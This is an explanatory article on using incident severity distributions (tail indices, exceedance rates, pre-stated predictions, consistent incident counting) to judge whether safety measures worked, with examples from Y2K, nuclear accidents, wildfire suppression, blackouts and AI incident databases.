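# Judging whether a safety intervention worked from changes in harm severity distributions

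## Severity distributions and what a mitigation can change in them

A severity distribution describes how incidents of one kind, such as plane crashes, terrorist attacks or software failures, divide between small events and large ones. Insurers, engineers and conflict researchers use these distributions to estimate how often very large events will occur. The distributions are also relevant to judging whether a *mitigation*, meaning a safety measure, rule or technology, has worked.

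When an organisation introduces a mitigation and no very large incident follows, it is usually hard to tell whether the mitigation's supporters are right that it worked, because such incidents were rare beforehand too. If one happens every ten years on average, at random times, the chance of seeing none in the next five years is about 61% even without the mitigation.

The repair of computer systems before the year 2000 shows how long such an argument can go unresolved. Many programs stored years as two digits, and people feared they would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Preparation cost about US$300 billion, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, and the date passed with only minor problems. The economist John Quiggin recalled in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory". Supporters credited the repairs, while sceptics, including Quiggin, pointed to the businesses,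 schools and whole countries that had done little and had also avoided serious problems. According to Quiggin, there was almost no serious research into whether the repairs had been worth it, and 25 years later hardly anyone has changed their mind.

### Incidents, severity and exceedance rates

An *incident* is one harmful event, but analysts have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database that counts an attack on one target in one city on one day as one incident, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three. Merging them would reduce the number of incidents and increase the severity of the worst one.

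*Severity* is the size of the harm in one incident, measured as deaths, money lost, or a level on a scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), for example, uses a record of 1,498 AI incidents with severity ratings for ten kinds of harm. It treats the ratings as ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Counting the incidents at level 4 or above therefore makes much more sense than averaging the levels.

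*Exposure* is the amount of activity that could produce incidents, such as reactor-years, miles driven or uses of an AI model. A *threshold* is the severity above which an analyst counts incidents or fits a curve, and the *tail* is the part of the distribution above a high threshold. Tails usually contain few incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of the incidents in the autonomous-vehicle series fall in the two lowest severity categories.

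The *exceedance rate* is the number of incidents above a given severity per unit of time or exposure, such as one incident a year with at least ten deaths. Most methods for judging mitigations amount to testing whether such a rate has fallen.

### Four families of distribution

The *survival function* of a severity distribution gives the chance that an incident has severity of at least $x$. Four families of distributions come up often. In the table, $u$ is the threshold where the tail starts, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution (the area under the bell curve to the left of a given value).

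| Family | Chance of severity $x$ or more | Behaviour of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, above $u$ | $e^{-(x-u)/m}$ | Each extra $m$ units of harm cuts the chance by the same factor |
| Lognormal | $1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$ | The logarithm of severity follows a bell curve |
| Power law (Pareto), above $u$ | $(x/u)^{-a}$ | Each tenfold increase in harm cuts the chance by the same factor |
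| Generalised Pareto, above $u$ | $\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{x-u}{s}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$ | Depends on the shape $\gamma$ |

The difference between adding and multiplying matters a great deal far out in the tail. Suppose two kinds of incident, one exponential ($m=20$) and one Pareto ($a=1.5$), both have a threshold of 10 deaths and an average of 30 deaths among the incidents above it. The chance that an incident above the threshold kills at least 100 people is 1.1% for the exponential and 3.2% for the Pareto. The chance that it kills at least 1,000 is about 3 in $10^{22}$ for the exponential and 1 in 1,000 for the Pareto. An analyst with a few dozen incidents, nearly all under 100 deaths, could easily struggle to tell the two apart, even though a thousand-death incident is practically impossible under the exponential.

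A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of extreme values falls more slowly than an exponential, so that a few events can make up most of the total harm. The Pareto and the lognormal are both heavy-tailed, but the lognormal resembles a thin-tailed distribution when $\sigma$ is small and a very heavy-tailed one when $\sigma$ is large. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, therefore warns against taking comfort when data turn out lognormal instead of Pareto.

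The generalised Pareto covers several of these cases in one formula. With $\gamma=0$ it is the exponential, with $\gamma$ above zero it has a power-law tail, and with $\gamma$ below zero it has a maximum severity. It is appealing because Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which incidents exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto, whatever the distribution's shape below the threshold. *Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll* (2021) relies on that result to model deaths in disasters.

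### The tail index, and why averages mislead

The *tail index* is the power $a$ in the Pareto survival function. A smaller index means a heavier tail. Two other conventions are also in use, and both cause mistakes.

Many papers give the exponent of the probability density instead, usually written $\alpha$. The density gives the relative chance of a severity of exactly $x$, and summing it over everything from $x$ upwards lowers the exponent by one, as Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, set out:

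$$p(x)\propto x^{-\alpha}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(X\ge x)=\left(\frac{x}{u}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)},\qquad a=\alpha-1.$$

For deaths in terrorist attacks, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch estimated a density exponent of 2.38, which makes the tail index 1.38. Raising the death threshold tenfold then makes an attack above it about 24 times less likely ($10^{1.38}$). Using 2.38 in the survival function by mistake would give 240. The term "tail index" can also cause errors, because *Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll* uses it for the generalised Pareto's shape $\gamma$. For positive shapes, the tail index as used here is $a=1/\gamma$, so a shape of 0.5 is an index of 2.

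A distribution with an index $a$ of 1 or less has no finite mean. If incidents are grouped into bands of 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000, and so on, each step up multiplies the deaths per incident by 10 and divides the chance of an incident by $10^a$. When $a$ is above 1, higher bands add less and less to the mean, and it stays finite. When $a$ is 1 or below, each band adds at least as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit. The variance depends on the square of severity, so by the same reasoning it is finite only if $a$ is above 2.

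*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) found a density exponent of 1.53 for wars between states, which gives an index of 0.53. A power law with an index below 1 has an infinite mean. The true mean for wars is finite, because a war can't kill more people than are alive, but the average of any war record still depends mostly on the largest war in it and jumps when a larger one occurs.

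Averages can be unreliable even when the true mean is finite. Taleb calculated how many observations it takes to make an average as stable as 30 observations make it under a normal distribution. A one-sided distribution with an index of 11/8, close to the terrorism figure, requires 8,632. The Pareto distribution behind the "80/20" rule, with an index of about 1.13, requires at least $10^{11}$. Under that Pareto distribution, 92% of observations lie below the true mean, so a short record will usually understate the average severity.

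When the tail is heavy, a fall in average deaths per incident after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule worked, because one extreme incident can dominate the average. An exceedance rate is steadier, since it counts the worst incident on record once, like any other above the threshold. But it ignores how far above the threshold each incident went, so the tail index is still needed to describe that part of the distribution.

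### Incident rate times severe share

The exceedance rate is a product:

$$\text{exceedance rate}=\text{incident rate}\times\text{share of incidents above the threshold}.$$

If there are 50 incidents a year and 2% are severe, there is one severe incident a year. This calculation holds for any distribution. The standard statistical model adds assumptions. For instance, *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013) assumes that incidents above the threshold arrive at random at a constant rate, and that their sizes do not depend on when they arrive.

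The share can be split again. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, calculate the chance that an event reaches a very large size by multiplying the share of events in the tail by the chance that an event in the tail reaches that size. A mitigation could change any of these parts. The next table starts from the 50 incidents above, calls an incident severe if it kills at least 10 people, and assumes a Pareto tail with an index of 1.5.

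| What the mitigation does | Incidents a year | Severe share | Severe incidents | Incidents with 1,000+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 2% | 1 a year | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Halves the incident rate | 25 | 2% | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Halves the severe share | 50 | 1% | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Halves the deaths in every incident | 50 | 0.7% | 1 in 2.8 years | 1 in 2,800 years |
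| Raises the tail index to 2 | 50 | 2% | 1 a year | 1 in 10,000 years |

Halving the incident rate and halving the share of incidents that become severe lead to the same number of severe incidents, but the first prevents accidents from starting, while the second keeps more of them from becoming severe. The first is also easier to detect. If there are 50 incidents a year and on average one is severe, halving the incident rate cuts the total to 25, which is visible within a year. Halving the severe share leaves the total at 50 and cuts severe incidents to an average of one every two years. That change is not visible within a year, because the chance of a year with no severe incident is 37% before the change and 61% after it.

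The last two rows are less obvious. Halving every death toll lowers the exceedance rate by the same factor, $2^{1.5}\approx2.8$, at every level of the tail. A fall in the incident rate would have the same effect, so distinguishing the two requires a count of the small incidents as well as the severe ones. Raising the tail index leaves the number of severe incidents unchanged but makes catastrophic ones ten times rarer. That may be the most valuable change in the table, but it is also the least likely to show up in a short record.

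Looking at either factor of the product alone is misleading. If people start reporting more minor incidents and the recorded total rises from 50 a year to 100, the severe share falls from 2% to 1% even though the number of severe incidents hasn't changed. If a mitigation stops only minor incidents, the total falls but the number of severe incidents stays the same. Changes in exposure can also mislead, because halving the activity halves the yearly incident rate even when each mile or use is as dangerous as before.

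Language models can have equal error rates but unequal severity tails. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 questions to each of 21 models and scored the errors on a severity scale that runs up to 4. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate, 0.586. In the upper part of the scale, though, the number of errors fell with each further point of severity by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral. Ranking the 21 models by these fitted slopes gave an order almost unrelated to ranking them by a simple measure of how many errors were severe, so which model has the worse tail depends partly on the measure.

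### A changed record, a changed distribution and a cause

The statement "the mitigation worked" combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that the observed record changed, that the underlying distribution changed, and that the mitigation caused the change.

Counting incidents can show whether the record changed, provided that people recorded them the same way throughout, but it shows little else. Mitigations often follow a disaster. When they do, the "before" period contains at least one extreme incident, so the "after" period tends to look better whether or not the mitigation worked.

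A claim that the underlying distribution has changed is a claim about the process that generates incidents, so it applies to future incidents as well as past ones. To support it, an analyst has to show that the old process would have been unlikely to produce the new record. This is hard when the distribution has a heavy tail. For example, large wars between states became rarer after the Second World War, but Clauset found that an unchanged process could easily have produced the same lull.

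Even a well-established change in the distribution does not by itself show what caused it. Climate scientists have long separated these two steps. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations panel on climate science, defines *detection* as showing that the climate has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason, and *attribution* as establishing the most likely causes. "Detection does not imply attribution", the report says. Attribution requires that the change fit the estimated response to the proposed cause and not fit plausible alternatives that leave that cause out. The report also notes that a failure to detect a change can simply mean that the effect is small relative to natural variation. Similarly, a mitigation may have a benefit that does not show up in a short record.

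A causal claim compares what happened with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened over the same period without the mitigation. The counterfactual may differ from the past because incident rates drift for many reasons, such as growing traffic, aging equipment and better medicine. Later IPCC wording, reproduced in ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions*, allows for a baseline that changes over time. Because of such changes, the UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates a simple before-and-after comparison as a weak estimate of the counterfactual, except in the rare cases where the policy is the only plausible explanation for the change.

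Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so analysts estimate it from a *comparison case*: a place, system or period without the mitigation. For the year-2000 repairs, critics pointed to South Korea and Russia, which, The Conversation reports, did far less without serious trouble. If those countries were as vulnerable as the ones that spent heavily, this is strong evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary. But they may have relied less on old software with two-digit dates. Supporters of the repairs also argued that work done in some places had protected those who did nothing, which Quiggin describes as a kind of herd immunity. If so, South Korea and Russia benefited from the mitigation too, and their experience cannot show what would have happened if nobody had made the repairs.

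## Saying in advance what change would count as success

The argument over the year-2000 repairs might have ended sooner if both sides had written down in 1999 what they expected to happen in the countries that had done little repair work. Once the results are in, supporters of a mitigation can nearly always find a measure that improved, such as the number of incidents, their average size, or the size of the worst one. Critics can just as easily pick a measure that got worse.

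The remedy is to predict the change from how the mitigation works, before looking at the data. Evaluators of health policy have a routine for this. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) advises analysts to decide beforehand whether an effect should be sudden or gradual and immediate or delayed. Its example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. Earlier research suggested that the short-term heart risks of second-hand smoke fade quickly once exposure stops, so the researchers who studied the ban assumed an immediate drop in hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies. They found a drop of 11%. Lung cancer would have been a poor outcome to choose because it develops so slowly that nobody could have predicted when the ban's effect should appear.

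With severity distributions there is more to predict, because different mitigations affect different parts of the distribution.

### What each type of mitigation should change

Some mitigations, such as fire inspections in factories, prevent incidents from starting. They lower the exceedance rate by the same factor at every severity and don't change the shape of the distribution. The worst fire of the decade will still probably be smaller, because the worst of 50 fires tends to be smaller than the worst of 100. With a Pareto tail of index 1.5, halving the number of incidents lowers the typical maximum by about 37%, so a smaller worst incident is not evidence of a thinner tail.

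Other mitigations, such as sprinklers, stop small incidents from growing. The number of fires stays the same, but fewer of them become large, and the improvement is larger further out in the tail.

A cap limits how much damage a single incident can do. If a bank blocks every transfer above $1 million, no single fraudulent transfer can cost more than that. One loss above the limit refutes the claim that the cap works, but years without one may be very weak evidence that it does.

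Better emergency response reduces harm after an incident. If faster ambulances save the same fraction of victims in every incident, the median and the maximum fall by the same factor and the tail index doesn't change. But very large incidents may overwhelm the ambulances, in which case the median falls but the tail doesn't.

A mitigation may cause displacement, meaning that harm moves to another target, method, place or time. Attackers who can't get into a guarded building may choose a crowded street instead, so recorded harm at guarded buildings falls while severity rises elsewhere.

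| What the mitigation does | Incident rate | Median severity | Tail index | Maximum possible severity | Observation that would count against this explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents incidents of all sizes | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Small incidents are as frequent as before |
| Stops escalation | Same | Same or lower | Rises | Same | The share of incidents above high thresholds does not fall |
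| Caps damage | Same | Same | Same well below the cap | Falls to the cap | A single incident above the cap |
| Improves the response | Same | Falls | Same | Falls by the same factor as the median | The median does not fall |
| Displaces harm | Falls where the mitigation applies, may rise elsewhere | May rise elsewhere | May fall elsewhere | May rise elsewhere | No increase in any place or method the harm could have moved to |

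These predictions hold only if the record includes every incident, however small, and most records leave out incidents below some minimum severity. Suppose severities above that minimum follow a power law, and better response reduces the severity of every incident by the same proportion. Some incidents then drop out of the record, and the distribution of the rest is unchanged. The recorded rate falls but the recorded median stays the same, so better response looks the same as prevention in the record.

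### A model of escalating accidents

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, proposed a simple model of nuclear accidents that makes the prediction for escalation precise. An accident begins with some initial damage $S_0$. With probability $\beta$ it continues to a further stage, which adds damage $\Lambda S_0$. With probability $\beta$ it continues again and adds $\Lambda^2 S_0$, and so on until it stops. The damage added over $n$ stages is

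$$S_n=S_0(\Lambda+\Lambda^2+\dots+\Lambda^n)=s^*(\Lambda^n-1),\qquad s^*=\frac{S_0\Lambda}{\Lambda-1},$$

and the chance of an accident lasting at least $n$ stages is $\beta^n$. Solving the first expression for $n$ and substituting it into the second gives, for $\Lambda$ above 1,

$$P(S\ge s)=\left(1+\frac{s}{s^*}\right)^{-a},\qquad a=\frac{|\ln\beta|}{\ln\Lambda}.$$

This treats the number of stages as continuous, which makes little difference for large accidents. The result is a generalised Pareto distribution with tail index $a$. If $\Lambda$ equals 1, each stage adds the same damage and the distribution is exponential. If $\Lambda$ is below 1, each stage adds less than the one before, so a mitigation that pushed $\Lambda$ below 1 would cap the total damage at $S_0\Lambda/(1-\Lambda)$.

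Sornette and colleagues fitted the model to a database of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents, and separately to the damage that earlier safety analyses had predicted. The real losses gave $\beta=0.95$ and $\Lambda=1.10$, for a tail index of about 0.54. The safety analyses gave $\beta=0.90$ and $\Lambda=1.05$, for an index of about 2.2. An error of about 5% in each parameter was therefore enough to make a tail with an infinite mean appear to have a finite one.

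If a mitigation, such as better operator training, cuts $\beta$ from 0.95 to 0.90 and leaves $\Lambda$ at 1.10, the index rises from about 0.54 to 1.11.

| Added damage, as a multiple of $S_0$ | Chance with $\beta=0.95$ | Chance with $\beta=0.90$ | Times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 71% | 49% | 1.4 |
| 100 or more | 29% | 7.8% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 or more | 8.8% | 0.68% | 13 |
| 10,000 or more | 2.6% | 0.054% | 48 |
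| 100,000 or more | 0.74% | 0.0042% | 176 |

The improvement grows with severity because it compounds. An accident has to pass through about 47 stages to add 1,000 times the initial damage, and the mitigation makes it slightly more likely to stop at each one. The mitigation also makes the average damage finite. Stage $k$ adds $(\beta\Lambda)^kS_0$ on average, counting accidents that stop before reaching it as adding zero. With $\beta=0.95$, $\beta\Lambda$ is 1.045, so each stage adds more on average than the one before, and the mean is infinite. With $\beta=0.90$, $\beta\Lambda$ is 0.99, and the mean is 99 times the initial damage.

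Anyone who expects a mitigation to work in this way should predict a reduction that gets larger at higher thresholds. If accidents of all sizes became rarer by the same factor, prevention would be a better explanation. The median falls from about 29 to 10 times the initial damage in this example, but it is less useful for distinguishing mitigation from prevention, because a mitigation that acted only at late stages would not change it.

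The model gives every stage the same $\beta$ and $\Lambda$, whereas a real plant has several barriers of different strengths, and a mitigation may improve just one of them. It also starts every accident with the same damage and lets the damage grow without limit. Sornette and colleagues present the growth rule as a rough average, not a description of how particular accidents unfold, and they caution that their database isn't reliable enough for policy recommendations. The fitted index of 0.54 is lower than the roughly 0.7 they measured directly from the losses, but the uncertainty in $\beta$ and $\Lambda$ is wide enough to cover both.

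Reducing the load on an electricity grid could change the family of the distribution of blackout sizes as well as its index. *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (Newman, Carreras and colleagues) reports that blackout sizes follow a power law over much of their range, but no blackout can be larger than the grid. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated grid of 1,000 components in which each failure shifts load onto the others. When components carry on average 60% of the load at which they fail, the number of failures has a roughly exponential tail. At 80%, there is a power-law region with an index of about 0.4. At 90%, a disturbance has an 80% chance of bringing down all 1,000 components.

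Dobson and colleagues also suggest that such gains may not last. Engineers strengthen the grid after a blackout, but demand keeps growing and gradually uses up the spare capacity. A prediction about a grid should therefore include how long the improvement is expected to last.

### When the remaining incidents look worse

Many mitigations work best against minor incidents. Suppose one prevents 70 of the 80 smallest incidents each year and has no effect on the others.

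| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with 1 death | 80 | 10 |
| Incidents with 10 deaths | 16 | 16 |
| Incidents with 100 deaths | 4 | 4 |
| Total deaths | 640 | 570 |
| Average deaths per incident | 6.4 | 19 |
| Median deaths per incident | 1 | 10 |
| Share of incidents with 100 deaths | 4% | 13% |

The mitigation saved 70 lives a year and added no severe incidents, yet average deaths per incident tripled, the median rose tenfold, and the share of incidents that were severe more than tripled. Fitting a power law to all the incidents makes the result look even worse, because the usual estimate of the tail index drops from about 1.8 to 0.5. When the threshold for the fit is set at 10 deaths, the estimate is about 2.2 in both years, because the mitigation changed nothing above that level.

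Wildfire suppression is a real example. Firefighters can put out most low-intensity fires quickly but can do little about a fire in extreme heat and wind, so the fires that remain are disproportionately extreme. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this the *suppression bias* in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. Hardly any landscape is free of suppression, so they had no good comparison case and instead simulated the same fires, in the same weather and with the same fuel, under several suppression policies and under none.

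In the simulation, the largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the area burned under maximum suppression, compared with 4% without suppression. The proportion of each fire that burned at high severity, a measure of damage to vegetation and soil, more than doubled on average. But the total area burned was smaller, and suppression in this model could only reduce the burning in a fire. The simulation leaves out a lot, including differences in terrain and fuel within a fire, but its pattern is close to that of US records, in which 1% of fires account for 98% of the area burned.

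Suppression made the trend look worse too. As the simulated climate became drier, the area burned grew by 5.0% a year under maximum suppression and by 1.8% a year without it. Suppression prevented much more of the burning in the mild early conditions than in the harsh later ones, so the increase started from a low base. An analyst who compared only growth rates would conclude that suppression was making fires worse.

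The direction of the bias depends on which fires the policy removes. Kreider and colleagues also simulated a policy that let mild fires burn and concentrated suppression on the more intense ones. It cut the proportion burned at high severity by about 15% to 17% compared with no suppression, though they note that this may not always be practical or safe.

Suppression may also add severe fires by leaving fuel for later ones, a process Kreider and colleagues did not simulate. *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests* (2014) included fuel build-up and found that strong suppression in mild weather increased the area that large fires burned in extreme weather. Researchers disagree about how general this is. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) discusses work by Moritz, who concluded that suppression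 does not cause large fires in the long term. The suppression bias should raise the severe *share* of fires at once, while fuel build-up should raise the *number* of large fires over years.

Analysts need to read exceedance rates alongside the shape of the distribution. If the share of severe incidents rises while the exceedance rate holds steady, that suggests small incidents have disappeared. A lower exceedance rate with an unchanged shape suggests prevention, which is how Sornette and colleagues interpret the nuclear record after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

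### Choosing thresholds and dates afterwards

Analysts who have seen the data can end up choosing the threshold or date that makes a mitigation look most effective, often without meaning to. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.

If an analyst tries severity thresholds of 10, 25 and 50 deaths and reports the one with the steepest fall, the reported P-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real one) will be too low. Cancer researchers have met the same problem when dividing patients into those with high and low levels of a substance in their tumours. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, warned that choosing the dividing line with the lowest P-value raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 40%. A P-value of 0.002 found this way is equivalent to only 0.05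 for a line chosen in advance. In *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (2026), the best dividing line among 104 brain-tumour patients gave a P-value of 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after a correction for the search.

Searching for the date of a change has similar effects. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) shows that a test which tries every possible date needs a stricter significance threshold than a test of one date fixed beforehand. False detections also cluster near the start and end of the series, and a recent mitigation falls near the end. The changes that pass the test also look larger than they are. In a simulation with 100 observations and roughly a 50% chance of detecting a real change, the average estimate was 62% too high.

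Choosing the form of the effect from the data can even produce an apparent effect where there was no intervention. In *A Methodological Framework for Model Selection in Interrupted Time Series Studies*, Lopez Bernal, Soumerai and Gasparrini (2018) examined a 2012 reform that involved English family doctors in purchasing hospital care, using Wales as a comparison. The model that best fitted the Welsh data showed a "highly significant" fall in hospital activity, although Wales had no such reform. The model they would have chosen beforehand, with a year of transition followed by a gradual change, showed no effect.

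The starting date also affected the result. In the English data, a series beginning in 2007 showed no effect on specialist visits, while one beginning in April 2010 showed a clear increase. There was a good reason to prefer the later start, because the earlier figures contained classification errors. But readers can trust this reason only if it would have led to the same choice whatever the result.

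Large US trials of heart drugs and supplements suggest that researchers report success less often when they must declare their main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found that 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 onwards, researchers had to declare that outcome in advance, and only 2 of 25 trials reported a significant benefit on it. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so researchers might have reported success if they could have chosen the main outcome afterwards. The new rule may not explain the whole drop, because this is a before-and-after comparison and approvals of new heart drugs were also declining at the time.

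### What to write down beforehand

A written prediction needs seven items. The example is an imaginary programme to fit gas pipelines with automatic shut-off valves, which should stop leaks from escalating but not prevent them.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Cost of each gas leak, adjusted for inflation |
| Threshold | $1 million, alongside a count of all leaks |
| Time window | Ten years before the work starts and ten years after it ends |
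| Direction | About as many leaks, fewer above $1 million, and a larger proportional fall above $10 million |
| Smallest effect that matters | Half as many leaks above $1 million per kilometre of pipeline |
| Comparison case | Pipelines of similar age and pressure without the valves |
| Rival explanations | Replacement of old pipes, lower gas use, new reporting rules |

The dates should come from installation records, not the leak data. Stating the smallest effect that matters helps readers interpret a finding of no effect. If that effect is a halving, a record too short to reveal it can't show that the valves failed. Each rival explanation should also have its own prediction. Replacing old pipes, for instance, should reduce the total number of leaks, which the valves would not do. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also recommend planning secondary analyses in advance, such as a second threshold,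 and correcting for the number of models tested.

A fixed plan may miss effects nobody thought of if analysts look only for what they predicted. They can still explore the rest of the record, provided that they treat what they find as a hypothesis to test on new data. They can also test predictions on new data when a mitigation is already in place and everyone has seen the results. They can write down what the mitigation should have done in another country, or should do over the next five years, and then check those records.

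## Building an incident record that can be compared over time

A written prediction is only useful if people recorded incidents in the same way before and after the mitigation. Often they didn't, because reporting rules changed, editors found new sources, or people reported more minor accidents after a bad one. An analyst therefore has to decide what counts as one incident, which harms to include and how to score them, how to measure exposure, and the severity below which many incidents go unrecorded.

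### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near harms from AI systems in the real world. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard it is for the editors to decide what counts as one incident. In the Netherlands, for example, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits. It is unclear when the faulty parts came into use, or when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. The database could hold one entry for the whole scandal or one for each family. A chatbot with millions of users can also make the same mistake thousands of times, and the editors have proposed listing such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield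 and colleagues, 2026) still lists the question of whether to count one incident or many as unsolved.

The choice of what counts as one incident can move the same harm from one end of the severity distribution to the other. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that used voice-changing software to take at least US$28 million from more than 20,000 people. The AI Incident Database lists the scam as one incident. An editor who counted by victim would record more than 20,000 incidents, averaging about US$1,400 each.

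Splitting a large incident into several entries can make the tail look heavier or thinner. Suppose five incidents killed 12, 15, 20, 40 and 400 people, and an editor splits the largest into equal entries. The last column of the table gives the usual estimate of the tail index above 10 deaths.

| How the record shows the largest incident | Entries with 10+ deaths | Entries with 100+ deaths | Estimated tail index |
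|---|---|---|---|
| One entry of 400 deaths | 5 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Four entries of 100 deaths | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Twenty entries of 20 deaths | 24 | 0 | 1.45 |

Every row totals 487 deaths. Four entries of 100 deaths make the tail look heavier because each is still much larger than the other incidents, while twenty entries of 20 make it look much thinner.

A rule that splits every incident into several entries can also make the record look as though a mitigation had worked. If each incident becomes four equal entries, an entry has at least 10 deaths only when the incident had at least 40. Under a Pareto tail with an index of 1.5, incidents with at least 40 deaths are one-eighth as common as those with at least 10. Each produces four entries, so splitting halves the number of entries with at least 10 deaths. With an index of 0.5, splitting would double it.

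The remedy is to write down one rule for what counts as an incident, apply it to the whole record, and then repeat the analysis under a reasonable alternative. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has a usable minimum for news reports. It counts an article as describing an incident only if the article identifies the main actor, the type of incident, the AI system, and either a time or a place.

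### Which harms to count, and what to divide by

The record should cover the harm that the mitigation is meant to reduce. Where there is a choice, it should preferably count harms that people can observe directly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that data on tangible harms such as injuries and financial losses are more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible ones.

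Combining several harms into one number requires an exchange rate between them. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured nuclear accidents in dollars and added $6 million for each death. That lets them compare very different accidents, but a higher value per death would move the deadliest ones further into the tail. An analyst who uses such a rate should apply it to the whole record, then repeat the analysis with other rates.

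The incident count should then be divided by a measure of exposure. Wheatley and colleagues use the number of reactors in operation, and for driverless cars the natural choice is miles driven. AI in general has no obvious equivalent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors AI incidents in the news and points out that they have fallen as a share of all AI news. But the amount of AI news is a poor measure of exposure, since it depends on product launches and other stories as well as on how much people use AI.

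The number of conversations would be a better measure for a chatbot, and hours of operation might be better for an AI agent that works alone for a day at a time. Companies hold most of these figures. An analyst who doesn't have them can try several rough measures, such as the number of users and revenue, and check whether the conclusion holds under each one.

### More reports without more harm

Severe incidents are hard to hide, while minor ones go unrecorded unless somebody bothers to report them. Suppose a company records 400 incidents a year, of which 12 are severe. It then introduces a mitigation and a simpler reporting form. The mitigation does nothing, but people now report twice as many minor incidents.

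| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | 12 | 12 |
| Minor incidents reported | 388 | 776 |
| All reported incidents | 400 | 788 |
| Severe share | 3.0% | 1.5% |

This misleading fall in the severe share has a P-value of about 0.09 on a standard test with one year of data on each side. The P-value drops to about 0.003 with three identical years on each side, so collecting more data makes the false conclusion seem better supported.

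Wheatley and colleagues found that the typical nuclear accident in their record cost much less after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They think it plausible that the industry both improved safety and reported more small events.

Analysts usually guard against gaps in the record by including only incidents above the severity at which it is nearly complete. To find that level, they can fit the tail at a series of thresholds. Missing small incidents make the estimated tail index too low, so the estimate should rise with the threshold and then level off. For nuclear accidents after 1980, Wheatley and colleagues got steady estimates of 0.5 to 0.6 with thresholds between $20 million and $1 billion, and lower estimates with thresholds below $20 million. The method isn't conclusive, because a change in the shape of the true distribution at that point could produce the same pattern.

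Comparing two lists gives a separate estimate of the total number of severe incidents. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 30 appear on both. The second list includes half of the incidents on the first, so it probably includes about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 100. This assumes that an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Two databases that both rely on newspapers will miss the same unreported incidents, so the true total will be higher than the estimate.

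An incident record can be very complete when many people report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the US aviation regulator. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. AI has no comparable reporting. Even inside companies, automatic monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

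### Three records of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the MIT AI Incident Tracker are all public, but they count different things.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions and research, reviewed by editors | News articles, sorted by language models | Reports in the AI Incident Database |
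| What it includes | Alleged harms and near harms | Actual harms (incidents) and plausible future harms (hazards) | The same incidents as its source |
| Size in late 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1,828 | About 18,100 | About 1,600 |
| Severity | Several optional classifications | A label from a language model | Five levels for each of 13 harms, from a language model |

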